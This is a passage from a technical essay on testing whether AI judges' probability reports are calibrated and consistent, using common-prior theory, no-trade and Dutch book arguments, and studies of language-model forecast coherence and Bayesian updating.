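A modest number of true answers can show which of two models is wrong, or that both are, and it is efficient to collect those answers where the models disagree. Roth and colleagues take a group of questions on which one model's probabilities are all higher than another's by some margin. The two models predict different shares of true statements for this group, so at least one prediction must be wrong. In the worked case, A reports 0.9 and B reports 0.1 on 30 questions. Whatever share of the statements is true, it differs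 from at least one report by 0.4 or more. The number of true answers needed depends on how large and how common the disagreements are, but not on how complex the models are.

Roth and colleagues then correct the contradicted model on that group, which lowers the model's average squared error, and repeat the process until the two models agree almost everywhere. This procedure guarantees agreement, but both models may still be wrong.

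Like cross-calibration, their method is too strict for judges with private information. When the judges with separate checks split 0.9 to 0.1, the correction moves both to 0.5. That improves the judges' predictions but does not mean either judge made a mistake.

To find a miscalibrated judge, the examiner can instead count errors among the disagreements. In the worked case, a calibrated judge is on the wrong side in 10% of all questions, so if the long-run disagreement rate is 30%, it can be on the wrong side in at most a third of the disagreements.

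Suppose the examiner obtains the true answers to 20 disagreements chosen at random. A calibrated judge would be wrong in 11 or more of them less than 4% of the time. If B is wrong in two thirds of all the disagreements, it will be wrong in 11 or more of the 20 about 91% of the time. If each judge is wrong in about half of all the disagreements, neither is calibrated, but the examiner will need more true answers to show it.

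### Causes and follow-up checks

The examiner can tell most of the causes apart by changing one thing and running the test again. It makes sense to begin with the checks that don't require knowing the true answers.

| Cause | Effect on the test | Follow-up check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling error or rounding | Calibrated judges can fail by a small margin | Use fresh questions and ranges instead of exact values; the failure disappears |
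| Random variation in a judge's reports | Even copies of one model can disagree too often | Average many reports per question; the failure shrinks or disappears |
| Choice of questions by the judges' reports | Judges with a common prior can fail badly | Use a random sample of all questions; the failure disappears |
| Same wrong base rate | Judges of unequal accuracy fail; equally accurate ones can pass | Multiply the odds of all reports by one factor; a single new base rate makes the judges pass |
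| One miscalibrated judge | The judges fail if the conflict is large enough | Label a random sample of disagreements; one judge is wrong too often |
| Different priors | The judges can pass or fail | Give both judges identical evidence and average their reports; a difference remains |
| Different private information | The judges pass, even with large disagreements | Give both judges identical evidence; the difference disappears |
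| Same mistake in every judge | The judges pass | Label a random sample that includes agreements; the reports do not match the true answers |

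## Whether trained models have a prior that could be shared

Giving two judges the same evidence can reveal a difference between their priors only if they have priors. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether rational people share a prior, and some doubt that the idea of a shared prior always makes sense. It is also unclear which part of a language model, if any, is its prior.

### The dispute over common priors

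The economist John Harsanyi held that people should assign different probabilities only if they have different information. Aumann summarized the reasoning in 1976, writing that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, reports that Harsanyi even thought rational criteria such as simplicity could determine the correct prior for a situation. Hédoin doubts this. Even the chance of winning a lottery depends on whether one believes it is fair, and two people with the same information may disagree about that.

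Aumann recognized that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree. He didn't find this conclusive, because each may suspect the other of a systematic bias. Lederman quotes Morris's stronger version of the argument, that frequent public disagreement among apparently rational people is perhaps the most compelling reason to reject common priors. Lederman answers that the argument relies on the further assumptions about common knowledge described earlier. He also considers a more moderate view, that scientists with similar training share a prior about their own field but perhaps not about other matters. A test of AI judges needs only this limited kind of shared prior, since all its statements are of one type.

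Morris (1995) also asked why economists treat tastes as personal but probabilities as shared, when Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. One common defense is that a theorist free to choose everyone's priors could explain any behavior, but Hédoin points out that letting tastes vary is just as arbitrary. There is a better reason to treat the two differently for AI judges, since a patch either fixes a bug or doesn't, so a report about it can be badly wrong in a way that a taste can't. This makes differences between reports worth explaining, but it doesn't prove that rational judges must start from one prior.

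Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questioned what a common prior means. If there really was an earlier time when the agents had the same information, whether they also had the same probabilities is a factual question that Bayesian reasoning does not settle. If the model only describes what the agents now believe about the world and about each other, there was no such earlier time, and Gul argued that the prior stage is meaningless.

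Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. According to Hédoin, Aumann proved that agents have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and always assign the same probabilities when they have the same information. Hédoin objects that the second condition only restates the disputed assumption.

*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) gave Gul a more informative answer, using his own example. In that example, restated here for a patch, A knows whether the patch is correct. B doesn't, and gives a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5 that it is. A considers these two reports equally likely, whether the patch is correct or not. No common prior fits, because A believes B's report is unrelated to whether the patch is correct, while B believes a correct patch is more likely when the report is 0.5. Yet there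 is no event for which it is common knowledge that A and B give different probabilities.

The disagreement appears when they value a ticket with these payments.

| | B reports 0.4 | B reports 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch correct | 0 | 0.22 |
| Patch wrong | 0.20 | 0.02 |

A expects 0.11 from the ticket whether the patch is correct or wrong, and B expects 0.12 whichever report it gives. Both figures are common knowledge, so A would sell the ticket at 0.115 and B would buy it. Bonanno and Nehring prove that two agents' beliefs fit a common prior, in a fairly weak sense, exactly when there is no such commonly known difference in any probability or expected value. The result applies only to present beliefs, so it needs no earlier stage.

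The no-trade test also works without an earlier stage, because a pass means only that the reports are consistent with a single prior. For similar reasons, Hellman and Pintér prefer the term "consistency of beliefs" to "common prior".

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued for common priors by asking where priors come from. Suppose two astronomers have the same data but different priors about whether the universe is finite. Hanson gives each a *pre-prior*, the probabilities the astronomer would assign before learning which prior each of them was going to get. He then requires the prior to be what results from updating the pre-prior on that assignment. If q is astronomer i's pre-prior, pᵢ is that astronomer's prior, and E is any event,

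q(E | everyone's priors) = pᵢ(E).

The right side depends only on the astronomer's own prior, so each astronomer must regard their own prior as evidence about the truth and the other's as adding nothing to it. If an astronomer thinks that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was just as likely to have swapped the two priors, the priors must be equal. An astronomer can keep a different prior only by believing that their own had a special origin. Hanson explains in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that this belief is hard to reconcile with ordinary accounts of how genes or culture shape people's outlooks.

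A forum post, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, calls Hanson's argument interesting but "not clearly right". Even if the argument is right, it describes how rational agents should regard their priors, and actual agents may fall short. Suppose a developer trains two models that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and one gives a patch 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. The seed has no connection with the patch, so by this argument two rational agents could not keep these numbers as their priors, but the models still report them.

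### What "prior" could mean for a trained model

In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg says that the nearest thing to a prior in a language model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to input. Two models trained on the same data end up with different weights if their random seeds differ. Judges from different developers therefore have no common prior, and Konigsberg considers this failure trivial.

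Models with different weights can still produce the same probabilities for the statements the examiner cares about. An exact match is unlikely, but the distance between two priors also matters. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a measure of this distance that limits how much agents can expect to win from each other when those expectations are common knowledge. If the distance is 0.05 and no payment in a bet exceeds $100, it can't be common knowledge that each agent expects to gain $5. New information can only reduce the distance. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also drops the assumption of a common prior in its analysis of agreement between people and AI, remarking that even two humans are unlikely to have one.

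If a model's weights are its prior, two copies of the model share that prior, and their instructions count as evidence. Suppose both copies estimate the probability that a patch is correct, and one is told that the patches come from an agent that is usually wrong. That copy has private information and should give a lower probability. If it is told only to "be strict", it has no direct information about the patch. Lowering its estimate from 0.8 to 0.6 would then be an error, unless it reasonably infers that someone asked for strictness because the patches are bad.

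A second possibility is to treat training data as private information added to a prior that all models share. This applies Aumann's hypothetical earlier stage to AI, and no model needs to have held the shared prior during training. Judges from different developers could then have a common prior despite their different weights. Konigsberg rejects this because he thinks different training data give models different ways of turning inputs into outputs, not different observations of the world. But training data can do both, since a model trained on a bug report for a software library has information about the library that another model may lack.

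This account is too flexible, because it can explain almost any difference between two models. It also fits some parts of training badly, since a random seed is not evidence about anything and a human rater's preference for confident answers is not evidence that a patch works.

Identical training data would not guarantee agreement either. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) examine the common claim that enough shared experience removes disagreement. The claim can fail if observers interpret the experience differently. Suppose judge A thinks good coding agents write long comments in 60% of their files and poor ones in 30%, and judge B thinks the percentages are the other way round. Both see 100 files by one agent, 60 of which have long comments. If both started with even odds, A now gives odds of about 200 million to one that the agent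 is good, and B gives the same odds that it is poor.

Two copies of one model have the same training data, whether we count that data as part of the prior or as evidence. Only their instructions and other inputs can differ.

Finally, a model may have no prior at all. Aumann's theorem then doesn't apply to any pair of models, even two copies of the same model. If two copies with different instructions give different reports, this shows only how the instructions affect the output. The no-trade test can still show that the judges aren't both calibrated, because it uses only their reports.

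### Konigsberg's argument that differences between models carry no evidence

Konigsberg argues that models have no beliefs. A model may write that there is a 70% chance of rain because that sentence is a likely continuation of its input. It computes probabilities for sequences of words, and none of these needs to be a probability of rain. If it changes its answer during a debate, it has computed a new output from a longer input, which Konigsberg distinguishes from revising a belief.

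He also argues that two models given the same prompt have no private information. Their answers differ because their developers built them differently, or because each model generates its words partly at random. He calls this *pseudo-disagreement*. In his view, we can learn only about the models from it, not about the world.

He considers the objection that models have internal states that track the truth, and replies that a thermometer tracks the temperature without believing that it is cold. But this comparison undermines his conclusion, because a thermometer is still useful evidence about the temperature. If two thermometers side by side show 5 and 25 degrees, at least one of them is wrong.

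Reports from calibrated judges are also evidence about a patch, whether or not the judges believe anything. Suppose half of all patches are correct. Judge A reports 0.9 or 0.1, judge B reports 0.7 or 0.3, both are calibrated, and their errors are independent given the truth. If A reports 0.9 and B reports 0.7, the odds that the patch is correct are 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1, a probability of about 0.95. If B reports 0.3 instead, the odds are 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1, so B's disagreement lowers the probability to about 0.79.

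The feasibility theorems don't require beliefs either. The earlier construction of a common prior from an answer key works for numbers from any source, as long as they are calibrated against the key. But judges can pass the test without matching the real answers, and if a model's reports are unrelated to the truth, Konigsberg is right that we can't learn anything about the world from them.

He is also right about two runs of one model on one prompt, where the reports differ only by random variation. His doubts about Aumann's theorem also stand, because the theorem needs agents that update by Bayes' rule. A model may contradict itself when someone rephrases a question, and experiments have measured violations of Bayes' rule.

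### Giving both judges identical evidence

To compare two judges directly, the examiner puts all the evidence into one text and gives it to both, with the same instructions and no tools. Each judge answers many times, and the examiner compares the averages. If each judge's answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, 25 runs per judge give a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference between the averages, so chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 0.2.

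It helps to ask for a probability both before and after showing a particular piece of evidence, such as a test result.

| Judge | Before the result | After a pass | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.69 | 9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

A and B disagree about how often patches are correct but give the test the same weight. A and C agree about how often patches are correct but disagree about how strongly a pass suggests that a patch is correct. Either difference rules out a common prior if the judges have the same information and update correctly.

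Such a gap appeared in the pilot scenario described earlier, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average answer was about six points higher than GPT-4o's. But if training data count as private information, giving both judges the same text does not fully equalize their evidence. The examiner can come closer by inventing the material, such as a fictional programming language documented in the prompt.

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, prove an agreement theorem that helps show what this comparison can establish. Instead of a common prior, the theorem assumes that two agents with the same information have the same probabilities. Each agent has a probability distribution for each event it might learn, including events it had thought impossible. These distributions must fit together by the ordinary rules of conditional probability.

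The theorem also requires that each agent be certain of its own probabilities, and that anything it is certain of, given its information, be on the list of events it might learn. If the theorem's conditions hold and the agents' probabilities for an event are common certainty (common knowledge with "gives probability 1" in place of "knows"), those probabilities are equal. The agents need matching probabilities only for the smallest event that contains the true state and is on both lists.

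One of Yang and Brandenburger's examples has four states, a, b, c and d, which we can think of as possible causes of a software failure. Before seeing any evidence, A is certain the cause is a or b, and B is certain it is c or d. If both then learn that it is a or b, each assigns probability 1/2 to a. An examiner who compared them on that evidence would find no difference, even though each began by ruling out everything the other thought possible. Agreement on one input therefore doesn't establish a common prior.

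In another example, both agents start out certain that the cause is d. A learns that it is b or c and becomes certain of b. B learns only that it isn't d and becomes certain of c. Both had given what they learned a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what they should now believe. They share a prior, yet it is common certainty that A gives b a probability of 1 and B gives it 0.

The theorem doesn't apply here because A's certainty about b and B's certainty about c go beyond their own information. Yang and Brandenburger show how to extend the lists to include such certainties. The event "b or c" is then on both lists, and the two judges assign it different probabilities. An examiner who questioned them before giving them any evidence would find perfect agreement, but would find that they disagree after telling both that "b or c" had occurred. The examiner should therefore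 try several kinds of evidence, including some that both judges would have considered very unlikely.

A lasting gap between two judges on a single input shows that they do not satisfy "same information, same probabilities" for that input. Matching reports do not establish the theorem's other conditions. A model that gives a different number each time may not be certain of its own probabilities, and Yang and Brandenburger do not know whether their theorem holds without that certainty.

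### Why the same text may not be the same evidence

Two AI judges can disagree because their training data end at different dates. Suppose a software library changed in June, judge A's data end in March, and judge B's end in September. Both read a patch that relies on the library's old behavior. A reports a 0.9 probability that the patch works and B reports 0.1, and each report may be reasonable given that judge's training data. If A's report falls to 0.1 when the examiner adds the library's release notes to the prompt, the gap came from a difference in information.

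*Post-training*, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, teaches it to follow instructions and answer in a particular manner. It can change the probabilities a model states without changing how well the model tells true statements from false ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with market prices for events that did happen. For most events, the models gave lower probabilities than the market. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed fairly close to the market, while Llama 4 Scout's forecasts were more cautious. Claude Sonnet 4 was occasionally above the market around 0.5 to 0.6 but avoided very high probabilities.

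Post-training may have made some of these models cautious, or the models may have weighted their sources differently. An examiner can look for a single rule that converts one judge's reports into the other's on every question, such as moving each report a fixed share of the way towards 0.5. If such a rule exists, a likely explanation is that the judges state their confidence differently.

A *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, can lead a model to mix the severity of errors into the probability it reports. Suppose missing a case of misbehavior is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. A monitor should then raise an alarm whenever the probability of misbehavior exceeds 0.1, but the probability it reports should stay the same. A model told to "catch everything" might report 0.6 where it would otherwise report 0.2. This is a practical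 version of the distinction between tastes and probabilities that Morris asked about. The examiner can avoid this by asking every judge only for a probability and accounting for the severity of errors afterwards.

The judges may also interpret the question differently. "This patch is correct" could mean that it passes the existing tests or that it works for every possible input, and a judge could reasonably give 0.9 to one and 0.6 to the other. Konigsberg suggests that wide differences between models can at least help identify difficult or ambiguous inputs. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) tested a similar idea on companies' calls with investors, which models from seven providers scored on thirteen measures. The researchers put each provider's scores on a common scale, so a general tendency to score high could not explain the differences. Calls on which the models differed more were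 not followed by significantly more disagreement among analysts, larger analyst errors, wider gaps between buying and selling prices, heavier trading or more variable returns.

These were scores, not probabilities, and a call can be ambiguous without affecting the market. Still, an examiner can't assume that a gap between judges means the text was ambiguous. A question with one definite meaning is safer, such as whether the patch passes every test in a named set.

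## Experiments on whether a model's stated probabilities behave like posteriors

Suppose an examiner asks one copy of a model whether a statement is true, asks another copy whether it is false, and subtracts the second copy's probability from 1. The copies have the same weights and read the same text, so the two results should match. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, collected the data for this comparison from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. They gave it 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The model's report was the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer. On average, it gave 0.24 to "the label applies" and 0.50 to "the label does not apply". The second copy's reports therefore imply an average probability of 0.50 that the label applies, compared with 0.24 from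 the first copy, so an outsider could earn an average of 0.26 per question by trading with the two.

Different priors can't explain this failure, because one model produced all the reports. An examiner needs to know whether each judge's own reports could come from a single distribution before blaming a failure between two judges on different priors. One judge's reports on unrelated questions always pass the no-trade test, so the examiner needs logically connected questions, or evidence whose correct effect is known.

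### Dutch books against a single model

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each fair by an agent's own probabilities but together guarantee that the agent loses money. Such a set exists exactly when the agent's probabilities break a basic rule of probability. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in models' answers to 30 sets of questions based on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Ten sets paired an event with its negation, ten gave one event at six increasingly strict thresholds, and ten contained two wordings of the same question. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers in separate conversations.

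| First event | Report | Second event | Report | Guaranteed profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 0.35 | China does not | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 0.60 | Russia controls at least 75% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| At least 1,000 people die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 | 0.03 | The death toll reaches four figures | 0.10 | 0.07 |

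In the Taiwan case, an outsider sells the model a ticket on each event for a total of 1.23, and exactly one ticket pays 1. In the Donbass case, the outsider buys the 70% ticket for 0.60 and sells the 75% ticket for 0.80. If the 75% ticket pays out, so does the 70% ticket.

When each question was asked in a separate conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions in a set were asked one after another in a single conversation, Gemini failed only 10% of the sets and Gemma one of the 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but keep no common representation from one conversation to the next.

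Part of the improvement may come from arithmetic, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.35 only has to subtract it from 1. AI judges usually assess each item in a new conversation, so the results from separate conversations are more relevant to them.

Those results probably make the models look worse than they are. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, so a total of 1.01 was treated the same as 1.23. The answers were also partly random, and one slip in the order of the six thresholds was enough to fail a set. One pair of wordings is also not quite equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen was therefore not necessarily wrong to give 70% to courts blocking certain restrictions on postal voting and 60% to courts striking them down.

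### Arbitrage on conditional probabilities

These 30 sets did not test the product rule, from which Bayes' rule follows. Under the product rule, the probability that A and B are both true equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Suppose a judge gives 0.5 to "the patch passes the tests", 0.6 to "the patch is correct, if it passes", and 0.4 to "the patch passes and is correct". The last number should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An outsider can make three trades at prices set by the judge's probabilities.

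| Trade | Passes and is correct | Passes but is wrong | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell one ticket on "passes and is correct" at 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Buy one ticket on "correct, if it passes" at 0.60, refunded if the patch fails | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Buy 0.6 of a ticket on "passes" at 0.50 each | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The outsider earns 0.10 whatever happens, which is the difference between the reported 0.4 and the required 0.3.

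*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, first posted in December 2024, applied this rule and nine others to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. The models answered each question separately. The paper measures a violation by the profit an outsider could guarantee by trading against a market maker whose prices move with each trade. Reports of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation score 0.01, the threshold for a failure. Reports of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is off by 0.10, but score almost 0.06 because errors near 0 and 1 count for more.

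The researchers then compared these scores with the models' Brier scores. A *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A positive correlation in this table means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, news questions | Failures by o1-mini, market questions |
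| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
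| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| P(A) = the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |

How closely forecasters follow the two rules about multiplying conditional probabilities best predicts their accuracy. The last rule is just as much a part of Bayesian updating, but following it predicts almost nothing here, so the results are not enough to conclude that accurate forecasters are good Bayesians. The study also covered few forecasters, and better models may simply be both more consistent with the rules and more accurate. But general ability does not seem to be the whole explanation, since the models' error rates on a college-level knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38.

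A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything obeys the first, second and last rules in the table, so consistency alone doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. The researchers also adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the arbitrage on one or two rules. This made the forecasts more consistent on those rules, but it did not reliably improve their consistency on the other rules or their accuracy.

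Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both consistency and accuracy. They started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the news before answering. For each question, they generated the opposite question, a list of alternative outcomes, and stricter or looser versions. The probabilities of a question and its opposite should sum to 1, but the average squared violation was 0.047, equivalent to a sum that is off by about 0.22. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, along with their reasoning, and revise the forecasts. This table compares the revised forecasts with the originals on 1,587 questions.

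| Method | Brier score | Violations in totals | Violations in order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Move the forecasts onto the set of consistent ones | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The forecasts in the last row are perfectly consistent but less accurate than the originals, so greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy. Random variation seems to explain only some of the violations. Averaging ten runs should shrink purely random errors by about two thirds, but in the second row it removed only about half of the violations.

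Some of the remaining violations may not be reasoning errors. The forecaster searched the news separately for each question, so it may have found different articles when asked whether an event would happen and whether it wouldn't. Two posteriors based on different evidence need not add up to 1. Without the forecaster's reasoning, which includes the evidence it found, the trained model's improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. A judge that runs its own tests or searches has the same problem, so the examiner should save the results of one search and reuse them for every version of a question.

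### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

An examiner can get a model's report by reading the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next token (a word or part of a word), or by asking it to write down a number. Li and colleagues used both methods on Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode turned off.

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. The model's token probabilities missed that total by 0.293 on average, and its written probabilities missed it by 0.122. The errors mostly went in opposite directions. By its token probabilities, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. In its written answers, it accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10.

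Two copies of the same model can seem to have different priors if an examiner reads token probabilities from one and written numbers from the other. On the questions about whether a label applies, the token probabilities average 0.24 and the written numbers average 0.34. An outsider could therefore earn 0.10 per question on average by betting with both copies, even though they answered identically worded questions.

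Written numbers are the better choice here, but they are coarse. The model gave 0.05 or 0.95 in 70% of its written answers, so an examiner would have to allow for rounding. Only 12% of its pairs had totals more than 0.1 away from 1, but those totals were often far off.

Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that its developer, TypeSafe, trained to return probabilities instead of text. Jev missed by 0.064, about five times what its random variation would explain. It gave slightly too much probability to each label, so its yes-or-no answers for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. When Li and colleagues asked it to choose among the labels in a single question, its probabilities always added up to 1, but they differed from its yes-or-no answers by 0.09 on average. An earlier audit that Li and colleagues cite found a violation of 0.045 for Jev on 48 examples of judging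 tasks.

Token probabilities have another problem when a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written that a patch is correct, "yes" is a very likely next word, even if it would have written 0.7 when asked for a number.

Either kind of report can influence what a model does without being coherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that do not form a proper probability distribution. A monitor that raises alarms exactly when its reported probability exceeds 0.1 may be acting faithfully on its reports even if they are not posteriors.

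### Updating when the correct posterior is known

A model's probabilities can be coherent even if it updates them incorrectly on evidence. To test this, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds in which each protein has measurable attributes with known probability distributions. The model receives these distributions, a prior and the results of some experiments, and reports a probability for each protein. The researchers can calculate the exact posterior.

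In one small example, four proteins have equal priors, and an experiment measures an attribute as −1.466. Under the stated distributions, the probability density of this result is 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and practically zero for the other two. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B reported 0.643 for Xylocorein and 0.357 for Nebulase. It favored the right protein, but at odds of less than 2 to 1 when the correct odds were 29 to 1. With reasoning, it gave the exact answer.

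Filbry and colleagues measured the distance between the exact posterior p and the model's report q by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

Σ p(θ)·log(p(θ)/q(θ)),

where the sum covers the proteins θ. It is zero when the two match and about 0.32 for Gemma's answer without reasoning. It becomes very large when a model rules out a protein that is still possible, which matters because no later evidence could revive that protein under Bayes' rule.

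In the main experiment, with eight proteins and up to six experiments, all five models tested without reasoning gave probabilities far from the exact posterior after a few results. They also chose worse experiments. By the end, the probability they gave to the true protein was on average at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the divergence from the exact posterior stayed close to zero however many results the models had seen, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal Bayesian.

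The other task was Twenty Questions, in which the model has to identify an animal. No one knows the exact probability that a given animal fits each answer, so the researchers asked the model to estimate it, one animal and one question at a time. They then multiplied these probabilities and compared the result with the model's overall report. The two soon diverged without reasoning, but with reasoning Gemma-4-31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

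Reasoning may help less in this task than it seems to, because the researchers used token probabilities for the models without reasoning and written probabilities for the models with it. Li and colleagues found that this choice alone can more than halve a model's inconsistency. The protein experiments used written probabilities throughout, so they are better evidence that reasoning helps.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no simple formula gives the posterior, so one has to approximate it by simulation. In an example with four proteins, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers.

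| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Near-exact posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronocortin | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Glycorectin | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Luminase | 0.04 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.85 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With reasoning alone, the model correctly identified that the problem required a simulation, but it couldn't run one and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced distributions with their averages and ruled out two proteins with a combined probability of over 0.4. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein.

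Smaller models without such help do worse. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence presented over several turns of a conversation. Their updates only occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior, although larger models came closer.

Training can also bring a model's choices closer to those of an ideal Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines versions of Gemma-2 9B that had to learn a traveller's preferences and recommend one of three flights. The version trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant made the same choice as that assistant 84% of the time. A version trained on the traveller's actual choices matched it 69% of the time, and the untrained model did little better than chance. These results cover only choices in one task, so they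 don't show whether the probabilities a model states elsewhere would behave like posteriors.

### Too little weight on the prior

In ProteinWorld the prompt supplies the prior and says how likely each result is. A judge reading a patch has to supply both itself. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models combine their own opinion with an answer proposed by a tool or a user. They describe the result by the equation

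final odds = (own odds)^w × effect of the evidence,

where Bayes' rule requires w = 1. For arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they measured. With w at 0.5, a model that had favored an answer by 9 to 1 would count that opinion as only 3 to 1.

If a model discounts its current opinion in this way whenever evidence arrives, the order of the evidence matters. Suppose the model starts at even odds, a passed test multiplies the odds by 9, and a failed documentation check divides them by 9. These should cancel, leaving a probability of 0.5. But if w is 0.5 and the pass comes first, the odds rise to 9, the discount shrinks them to 3, and the failed check reduces them to 3/9, a probability of 0.25. In the opposite order, the probability ends at 0.75. Kawada and Kellis found order effects of this kind when they gave models several pieces of evidence in turn.

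Models also used evidence they had already rejected. On logic puzzles, models that correctly judged a proposed answer to be invalid still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time. An examiner therefore can't assume that a judge who can identify the fault in a test result has discounted that result.

### Predictable updates

A Bayesian agent's posteriors average out to its prior, so it can't predict which way its own opinion will move. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*.

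In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether models update like Bayesians by fitting a straight line that predicts the change in a model's probability from its starting value. For a Bayesian, the slope should be zero. A slope of 0.1 means that if a model starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, the gap of 0.5 grows to 0.55 on average. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 as the models reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and whether to accept academic papers. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. The average slope per step of reasoning was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for opinions and 0.09 for papers. On forecasting questions, models with more predictable updates were also less accurate.

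The probabilities in this study are GPT-4o's estimates of how confident the models sounded in their reasoning, not probabilities the models stated. A model that begins cautiously and ends with a plain conclusion could therefore produce a positive slope even if its confidence did not change. Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates push the slope in the negative direction, because an initial estimate that is too high tends to be followed by an apparent fall.

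Models can also overreact to new evidence. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a model repeatedly forecast the next values of a series of numbers. In all six conditions, when the model raised a forecast, the new forecast tended to be too high. A Bayesian with a mistaken prior about how long changes last could make the same error, so overreaction alone doesn't prove that a model breaks Bayes' rule.

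A model's own answers can influence its later ones too. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one conversation. Its average token probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. An examiner who wants to average a judge's reports should therefore collect them in separate conversations.

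### The order of the evidence

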